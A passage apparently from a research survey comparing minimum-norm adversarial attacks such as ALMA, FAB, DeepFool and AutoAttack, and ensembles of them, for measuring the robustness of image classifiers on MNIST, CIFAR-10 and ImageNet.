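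The hardest case in these comparisons was an MNIST network trained for provable robustness. The median perturbation size was 1.26 for ALMA and 1.37 for SuperDeepFool, but 3.34 for FAB and 5.31 for DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the class of fewer than 5% of the images, although it computed about 90,000 gradients for each. If FAB had been the only attack used, the network would have looked more than twice as robust as it did under ALMA.

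No method was best everywhere, which is the main argument for combining several and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image. On their ImageNet subset, with a Euclidean budget of 4.7, Liang and colleagues found that the best single combination of solver and loss reduced the network's accuracy to 42.4%, while combining APGD and PWCF with both losses reduced it to 40.5%. Changing one member of an ensemble can affect measured accuracy even more. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the targeted APGD attack in AutoAttack with SuperDeepFool, the measured accuracy of six CIFAR-10 networks changed by −4.2 to +0.8 percentage points.

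Scionis and colleagues studied ensembles more systematically in 2026. They ran seven minimum-norm attacks with random restarts and different target classes, and took the shortest perturbation found for each image as the reference. From this pool, they built ensembles that stay within a query limit, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. They compared these ensembles with AutoAttack, which is itself an ensemble, so their results do not measure how much a single method overestimates R.

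Their score measures how close an attack comes to the reference. If M is the largest reference distance, m the mean reference distance and m_a the mean distance found by the attack, with longer distances counted as M, the score is

(M − m_a)/(M − m).

An attack can score close to 100% and still overestimate distances considerably. For example, if the largest distance is five times the mean, an attack that scores 96% overestimates the mean distance by 16%.

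With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles scored at least as high as AutoAttack on all 13 test networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network in ℓ2, where AutoAttack scored 93.7% and the ensemble 98.4%. At a budget of 3.0, this network's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. At the standard budget, the ensembles beat AutoAttack by an average of 1.5 percentage points in ℓ2 and 0.6 in ℓ1, while AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points in ℓ∞. AutoAttack's scores are approximate, because it gives no distances and Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve from ten budgets.

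In the Euclidean ensemble, the first runs of ALMA and the other selected attacks use only 3,300 of the 12,000 queries, and random restarts and runs aimed at particular classes use the other 8,700. Scionis and colleagues chose this allocation by repeatedly adding whatever improved the score most per query, and they stopped some runs early because further steps rarely shortened the perturbation. Beyond a certain point, then, starting a new search improved the score more per query than refining an old one, as we would expect if many inputs have several local minimisers at similar distances.

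The reference is only the best result from one pool of gradient-based attacks. If a network's gradients are uninformative, every attack in the pool can fail in the same way, and an ensemble can score almost 100% even though the distances it finds are far above R.
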